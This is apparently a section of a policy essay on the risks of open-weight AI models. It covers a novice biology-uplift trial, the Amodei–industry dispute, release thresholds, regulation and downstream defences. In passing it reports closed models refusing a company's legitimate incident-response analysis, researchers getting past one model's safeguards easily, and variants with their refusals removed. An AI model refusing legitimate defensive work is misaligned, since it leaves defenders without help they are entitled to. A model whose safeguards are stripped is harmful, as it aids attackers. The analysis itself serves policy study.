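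Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

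The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed without AI, about 14% would succeed with it, though anything from 7% to 26% would fit the data.

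People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and novices had trouble spotting the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because far fewer succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and it didn't test people who already had scientific training.

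The researchers used only closed models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but without safety classifiers. Participants therefore got roughly the help that an equally capable open-weight model could give without filters. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by the four to eight months measured in other fields, people could download models of that ability by the spring of 2026. The trial suggests that those models add only modestly to what a novice can do with the internet. It didn't test stronger models or more skilled users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

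### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute over attackers and defenders became public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared and the US government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter on July 24 that had 25 signatories. PPC Land reported 77 signatories a few days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by August 2. Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, were among the later signatories.

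Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and modified variants are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It also argues that more people can find and fix a model's flaws if they can examine it, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

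Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post three days later. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

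His main example was biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. A model might help design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions.

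Both sides have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many other signatories host open-weight models or build products on them. Anthropic's business depends on closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect that business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by training on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If true, that would give Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

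The letter's argument is strongest for software. A company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own code, then send the patch to every customer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, which helps them notice intrusions. The advantage is smaller for a hospital that takes months to install a patch.

For biology, Amodei's argument is more convincing. The letter mentions cyberattacks but not biological ones, and human bodies can't be patched like software. However, his example requires a model that could make weaponising a virus quick, and the novice trial suggests that mid-2025 models were far from making it quick for beginners. Both sides could therefore be right about their own examples, since the strongest case against open release is about future models in biology, while much of the case for it rests on what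 current models do for software and business.

### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is the best documented case of an open-weight model helping defenders. After the company's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, staff had to work out what the attackers had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

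Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped staff reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says AI did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' code on the company's systems during the analysis.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks. Its weak refusals are dangerous when an attacker uses it, but they made it useful here, because analysing an attack and planning one can require very similar requests. Kapoor and colleagues described this problem in 2024, noting that a company can't easily tell legitimate searches for software flaws from malicious ones.

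The case shows that safeguards on closed services can hinder defenders when they urgently need help, and that an open-weight model can solve this. But the refusals came from the safeguards rather than from the weights being closed, so a closed service could have done the same analysis if Hugging Face had arranged special access in advance, as Anthropic's verification programme allows for some security work. The open-weight model would still have had the advantage of keeping the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own machines.

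Help Net Security overstates the case when it treats the incident as proof that effective defence would have been impossible without switching models. Hugging Face compared hours of work with days, and did not say how much damage the extra speed prevented. It also has more AI expertise and computing power than most attack victims, so a small company might not have been able to do the same.

A single successful defence also can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. This case shows that defenders can reduce successful attacks, but not that the reduction exceeds the 33% threshold from the earlier example. OpenAI's closed models carried out the attack, so the case is not evidence of how much open-weight models help attackers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised testing a capable model and having it ready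 on private machines before an attack.

### Research, privacy, competition and power

Open weights help defend against attacks, and safety research also depends heavily on them. The researchers who found that fine-tuning could undo tamper-resistant safeguards, for example, needed weights they could change. Open weights also let other people repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, which they can't do if a company has withdrawn it. Kapoor and colleagues add that some studies, such as simulations of online behaviour that include abuse, need models without safety filters. But to find out where a model's biases came from, researchers usually need the training data too.

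Privacy matters most to organisations such as hospitals and banks, which may be unwilling or forbidden to send records to another company. An open-weight model provides this privacy only if the organisation runs it itself. A hospital that uses one through a hosting company still has to trust that company with its data.

Open weights also make it easier to compete with the largest AI companies, because a small business can adapt an existing model without paying to train one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million in processor time at early 2024 prices. Meta's release spared other companies that expense. But such releases do little to reduce the concentration of power among chipmakers, and may increase demand for their products.

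The political benefit of open release is harder to measure. The developer of a closed model decides what it will and won't do for everyone who uses it. When a government order led Anthropic to disable two of its models in June 2026, people running their own copies of open-weight models could keep working. That independence protects users from bad orders, but it also makes justified orders harder to enforce against criminals. Kapoor and colleagues also warn about monoculture, in which so many products depend on one model that a single fault affects them all. Open weights make it easier to create different versions, though a fault in a popular open-weight model would also spread to its variants.

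Most of these benefits don't require a model that is dangerous in every field. A shop that wants a private customer service assistant loses nothing if the model knows little about virology. The risks and benefits are harder to separate in cybersecurity, where defenders want the same abilities as attackers, and in safety research, where the most dangerous models may be the most worth studying. Delaying the release of a model with a new dangerous ability would therefore have little effect on most users, but could greatly hinder independent defenders and researchers.

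### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that people should use the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available to prepare for it. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer", and it starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner argues that although the best model gets more expensive to train each year, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a huge computing cluster today may run on a powerful home computer a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could guard a few large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep an AI ability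 scarce forever would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

She therefore prefers to use the buffer to build defences. Software companies could use the best closed models to make their products more secure before criminals have similar models. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had called for "societal adaptation" of this kind, arguing that controlling AI's spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single barrier, while many separate defences can still work if one fails.

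If a defence takes longer to put in place than the buffer lasts, people are exposed for the difference. With a six-month buffer, a software repair that takes three months to write and install is ready in time. A hospital that needs nine months is exposed for three months, and a vaccine programme that takes three years leaves people exposed for two and a half years.

A lag of four to eight months may therefore be enough for well-run software companies, but it is probably too short for many hospitals and local governments, and much too short for new vaccines. That lag covers only the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Toner's buffer starts earlier if researchers see an ability coming before any model has it. In April 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. Governments that started work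 then would have had far more than eight months. Warning time helps only if defenders act on it, and those who need the most time are often short of money.

The buffer can also disappear without a new release. Toner herself worries that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Reasoning training showed how this could happen when it greatly improved an existing open-weight model for very little money. She thinks adaptation could fail if AI advances very fast or the defences prove too hard to build, but she still considers it a better aim than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

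Toner limits this argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have a lot of experience adapting to criminals with better tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

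## What can governments, hosts and developers still do?

A developer can keep a dangerous model from everyone until it publishes the weights. After that, hosting sites, cloud companies and police can make misuse harder, and defenders can limit the damage, but nobody can recall the copies. Measures taken before release are therefore the most effective, but they also keep the model from honest users.

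### Testing altered copies

Before release, a developer can modify its model as an attacker would and test that version as well as the one it plans to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues consider such tests a necessary step before an open release near the frontier. They want testers to try other changes besides fine-tuning, such as merging the model with a second one or storing its weights less precisely.

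They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases a large model's dangerous abilities more than a small one's. A developer that tests only the smallest model in a family could therefore underestimate how dangerous the largest could be. They recommend retesting whenever the training data, the model's tools or the planned form of release changes substantially.

Such tests can protect people from every later user, because the developer can act on the results before anyone else has a copy. They miss abilities that people learn to draw out later, as happened when Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model. They also take skilled staff and computing time, and leave the developer with a deliberately dangerous model to guard or delete. A developer that doesn't want to know the results can skip the tests unless a law requires them.

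### Stricter thresholds for open weights

A developer also has to decide in advance how much risk would make it change its plans. Tse and colleagues judge this along four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model. Published weights may run in a bank, a hospital or someone's bedroom, with no common monitoring.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause the harm. Human users range from ordinary people with ready-made jailbreaks to groups with resources like an AI company's.
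- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get from it by fine-tuning. A developer can judge a closed model with its safeguards in place.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the risk from the model's ability, its environment and the number of people who could do harm exceeds what society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment less controlled and increases the number of people who could do harm, so an open-weight model crosses the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

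Tse and colleagues give no formula, but a simple one shows how much lower the threshold might be. Suppose N people try to misuse a model, a closed service stops a share b of them, and each of the others does harm h on average. The total harm is N(1 − b)h. If an open-weight model stops nobody, it does the same total harm when the average harm per attempt is only (1 − b)h. So if the closed service stops 75% of people, developers should accept a quarter as much harm per attempt from open weights, and if it stops only 20%, they should accept 80% as much. The case for much stricter thresholds therefore depends on closed services having good safeguards.

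The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because even variants without refusals would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it should restrict the release or do it in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release until a new evaluation.

Notably, Z.ai helped write this framework and was willing to set stricter thresholds for open weights, even though it sells models itself. The framework relies on overall judgement, however, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It also lets the threshold depend on how resilient the receiving society is. But a public download reaches every society at once, and a model that well-defended companies can cope with may still be too dangerous for a hospital.

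### Releasing a model in stages

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues. Security partners vetted by the company first tested the model in controlled settings. More people then got access, including through Z.ai's service, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The early stages let defenders use a new model before criminals have private copies, and let the developer cancel the last stage if something goes wrong. But Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques, so the stages did not make the model hard to misuse. The extra testing delayed the launch by only two weeks, which is too little time for slow defenders such as hospitals.

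Developers can also let only approved users download the weights. This suits researchers who need to change a model, but each user holds a complete copy that could leak, as LLaMA did. Small organisations without connections to the developer may also wait longest for access, though they often have the weakest defences.

### Amodei's three proposals

In his reply to the July letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei called on governments to do three things:

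1. Stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He writes that this takes much less computation than training from scratch, and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones.
3. Require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

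The first two proposals mainly address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. The proposals could also reduce misuse indirectly by weakening or delaying Chinese open-weight models.

Amodei opposes barring American companies from using Chinese models. He argues that a ban would not make anyone safer, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A criminal could ignore the ban and download the weights, and law-abiding companies would lose a cheap product. His argument is weaker for businesses that host models for others. If American hosts could not offer Kimi K3, a criminal who couldn't afford a cluster would have to find a foreign host.

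The third proposal applies more directly to misuse. Amodei thinks that testing would have to be worldwide to work, and that China might agree to it because it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He does not say in his post what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer could still publish the model, the test would only warn people; otherwise, the rule would be a licence requirement for the most capable models.

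*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible. But it warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated groups. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* is closer to Amodei's position. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks as other developers do.

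### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already requires tests of the most capable models. Its rules are lighter for models released under a free and open-source licence. Developers of these models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

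This exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × active parameters × tokens of training text.

For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the threshold if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens.

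The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, comply.

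The Act therefore reaches large developers that do business in Europe, including foreign ones. The threat of a fine can influence a company before it publishes a model. After publication, an order to withdraw the model does not affect private copies, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European business. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* also finds significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with cyberattacks that use open-weight models.

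The Act is also weak against people who modify a model. Someone who changes a model's abilities or risks enough becomes its legal provider, with duties of their own. The Commission's guidelines suggest applying this when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that would take about 2.3 million H100 processor-hours at 40% of full speed, or about $7 million at $3 an hour. Muennighoff and colleagues spent about $21 to improve a model, and removing refusals can be even cheaper. The guidelines' test therefore gives little reason to treat someone who uploads an abliterated model as its provider.

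### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people's lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

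The law doesn't exempt open-weight models or require state approval before release. Its computing threshold is ten times the European one, so Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below it. Kimi K3 would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. A young company could also publish a very capable model while its revenue was still below $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Incident reports help less with open weights than with a closed service, because a company can't report misuse of a private copy if it doesn't know about it. The public plans are more useful because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it tested before release.

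These laws burden developers much less than a licence requirement would, and they barely affect researchers and small companies. But they don't stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, as long as it discloses what the law requires.

### The United States after Kimi K3

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with computing power above a set threshold, but exempted public weights, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains.

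This exemption meant that a company that could not send its best weights to a customer in China could publish them for everyone, including that customer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from this kind of mismatch. But to control published weights, the government would have had to restrict publication within the United States too, since anyone abroad can download weights published there. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

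The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but in June 2026 it used export law to issue an order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Access to Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained available only to approved American institutions. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) confirms that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later, and the government had nobody to send a similar letter to about private copies of that model.

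Kimi K3 appeared in July, and some American officials considered banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also described a proposal to make companies liable for hosting such models, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table".

A ban would have affected many businesses. Chinese models handled about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, according to National Law Review. The figure doesn't cover all AI use, because many people go directly to a company such as OpenAI.

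Some critics think that restricting American open-weight models would backfire. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that export controls would force developers to check who downloads their models, which would end open access but do little about misuse inside the United States. Another article in the journal predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and governments around the world towards Chinese models.

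### The November limits on overseas computing

The government's next major step was a rule on the use of American chips through data centres abroad, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced on November 15, 2026. The United States already restricted the export of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in another country.

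The new rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide more than a certain amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country on the American arms-embargo list. It also covers Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need permission for chips it already has if it starts using them for such a customer. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership.

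The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats from TechCrunch.

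At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would perform a little under 10²⁵ operations in a year and take about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. Running a model takes far fewer processors. Moonshot recommends 64 for Kimi K3, and Qwen3.6-27B runs on one. The rule can slow down a Chinese company that trains new models, but it doesn't stop a criminal from running a model that is already public. It also doesn't cover a criminal group based in London or Lagos.

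The rule may have delayed some releases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot may take 12 months or longer between major models instead of about six. The article gives no source for these forecasts and appeared only nine days after the rule took effect. It also says the rule will probably hurt the United States in the long term by giving Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips and more efficient training methods.

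The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. If a court agreed that it did, the government might lose its main new way to delay Chinese open-weight models.

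Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints". Chips are a plausible chokepoint because few companies can make them and training a model takes thousands of them. Controls would work poorly on published weights, since anyone with a copy can make another.

### Hosting sites

Once the weights are public, sites such as Hugging Face can remove dangerous variants, require an account before a download, or check the identity of people who want the riskiest models. Tse and colleagues call these sites the natural place for such controls, because users no longer have to go through the developer to get the model.

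Removing a model from a hosting site stops people who would give up if they couldn't find a ready-made one. It does little against someone who already has a copy, can remove the refusals without help, or uses another site, such as ModelScope, a large Chinese host. Tse and colleagues point out that conditions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified variant.

A site could test each new model with a few hundred harmful requests and restrict the models that never refuse. But Hugging Face needed a model with weak refusals to investigate the attack on its systems. Restricting every such model would hinder other defenders, especially those without time to apply for access during an attack. Removing custom models made to depict a particular child does almost no harm by comparison, because those models have no legitimate use.

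Sites and investigators may also be able to trace a variant to the model it came from. One method compares its weights with those of known models. Another puts a hidden mark in the weights before release. Neither method identifies the person who used the model. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that the methods still make anonymous misuse harder.

### Cloud companies

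Most people who want to run the largest open-weight models have to rent processors. A cloud company can therefore check its customers' identities, investigate reports of attacks from its machines and shut those machines down. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, says that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

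The checks under the November rule are poorly suited to this purpose because they identify customers owned by Chinese companies, not customers committing fraud. A rule aimed at misuse would also need a much lower threshold. Kimi K3 needs at least eleven H200s that can exchange data quickly, so a criminal couldn't easily spread one copy across several cloud companies to avoid attention. A check on anyone renting eleven or more connected processors would cover private copies of Kimi K3 on rented machines.

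It would also cover many universities and small businesses. Suppose 100,000 customers rent that many processors and ten of them are criminals. A check that flags 90% of criminals and 1% of honest customers would flag nine criminals and about 1,000 honest customers. These figures are invented, but they show why a cloud company would need further evidence before closing an account. To get it, the company might have to inspect private work, and many organisations use open weights to keep their work private.

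Someone could avoid all of these checks by running a small model on a home computer, using a stolen account, or renting from a cloud company in a country that doesn't enforce the rules. Cloud checks are therefore more useful against a long campaign with many agents than against someone who wants advice on making one weapon.

### Police

Police can ask a company for records when a suspect has used its closed service, but if the suspect ran a private copy of a model, most of the evidence is on the suspect's own computer or a rented one. RUSI argues that the British government should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use of these models becomes routine.

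Governments could clarify, for example, when a cloud company must preserve a suspect's model and conversations with it, and whether police may run a seized model to learn what it can do. The conversations may be stronger evidence of a plan than the model itself, since thousands of people could have the same file for lawful reasons.

Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a report that proposes a taskforce to record how criminal groups use AI, and a working group at Europol, the European Union's police agency. The report also recommends using police intelligence to inform how evaluators test models. The taskforce's records could reduce the detection bias in the current evidence, because police would learn about private models from seized computers as well as from developers' reports.

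Police can disrupt criminals without knowing which model they use. In Operation Endgame, police forces from several countries have acted against the services and tools that cybercriminals share. Wilson and Uren call it a great success in *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot*, but say that criminal businesses recover, so police have to keep disrupting them. Such operations work best against groups that need customers, payments and suppliers. They are less likely to find someone working alone on a private computer before that person attacks.

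### Defences that work whatever the model

Better defences protect people against misuse of open and closed models, and against criminals who use no AI. They also don't require anyone to identify the attacker. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* makes them half of its proposed strategy for Europe, which has to deal with powerful models it doesn't control.

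Two British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government plans to expand them. This is progress, but the number is a poor measure of the remaining risk, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities are left or how many of those 1,000 an attacker could have used. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, told ITPro that the wider plan included no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers.

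Biological defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA. Before making the sequence a customer has ordered, a company compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens. It can also check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. This could stop someone who has followed a model's instructions correctly but still needs the DNA.

Even if nine out of ten DNA companies screen every order, an attacker who knows which one doesn't can use it. They might also order short pieces from several companies and join them together. Screening therefore works best when it is mandatory, covers short sequences and lets companies compare suspicious orders. It costs companies money and delays some legitimate research, but it affects far fewer people than a restriction on AI models would. It does nothing against an attacker who already has a pathogen or can make the DNA themselves.

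### The case against trying to restrict open weights

Restrictions on open weights face several practical problems. If one country bans a model, people can download it in another, and companies can move their work abroad. A single large developer that keeps publishing weights can supply the whole world. Even if all of them stop, an employee or a thief can leak a model. To remove copies that people already have, a government has to find them on private computers.

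Lawmaking is also slow compared with AI development. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. A worldwide agreement would probably take even longer. Open-weight models take four to eight months to match closed ones on the tests described earlier. Governments can act faster by order, as the letter to Anthropic showed, but such orders give outsiders less chance to object, and courts may strike them down.

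Bans have not stopped other illegal digital files from spreading. Pirated films remain easy to find after decades of enforcement, and child sexual abuse imagery still circulates despite severe penalties and wide agreement that it should be illegal. A ban on possessing certain model weights would have less public support, and weights can be encrypted like any other file. To enforce it, a government might need access to everyone's computers, which is close to the surveillance Bostrom considered for a vulnerable world. The government could also abuse that access, and the harm might outlast the danger from any one model.

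These points make a strong case against banning possession, but a much weaker one against rules for developers. Only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, and governments usually know who they are, so they can enforce a testing requirement without searching homes. Enforcement will become harder as training gets cheaper and more organisations can afford it.

A worldwide agreement also looks more plausible for a few very dangerous models than for open weights in general. A second Lawfare article predicts that the Chinese government will not tolerate for long the release of ever more powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. A Chinese national standards committee has called for clearer prohibited uses and security duties for open models, according to Tse and colleagues. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the British prime minister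 has promised to press for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. None of this is an agreement, and AI develops quickly enough that a year is a long time to wait for a summit.

### What partial measures can achieve

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a measure can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Locks don't stop every burglar, but they make burglary harder and give the police more time. If a hosting site, a cloud company, a DNA company and the police each stop half of the attackers who reach them, only about 6% of attackers get past all four.

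The four layers probably don't fail independently. A skilled group that can prepare its own model can also hide its identity from a cloud company and split up its DNA orders. In the earlier example, skilled groups made only 1% of the attempts but accounted for about 99% of the expected successes. If the four layers stopped every unskilled attacker but no skilled ones, they would reduce attempts by 99% but expected successes by only about 1%. Governments should therefore judge a measure by whether it hinders skilled groups. The number of accounts banned or files removed is a poor guide to that.

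For common crimes such as fraud and making abuse imagery, removing ready-made tools could prevent a lot of harm even if experts can still make their own. Many of the people who commit these crimes have little skill, and each of them can hurt someone.

Delay can help against both skilled and unskilled groups, because neither can use a model that doesn't exist yet. If limits on chips, action against distillation and staged releases together extended the lag from six months to nine, the hospital that needs nine months to install a fix could be ready in time, but a vaccine programme would still be far too late.
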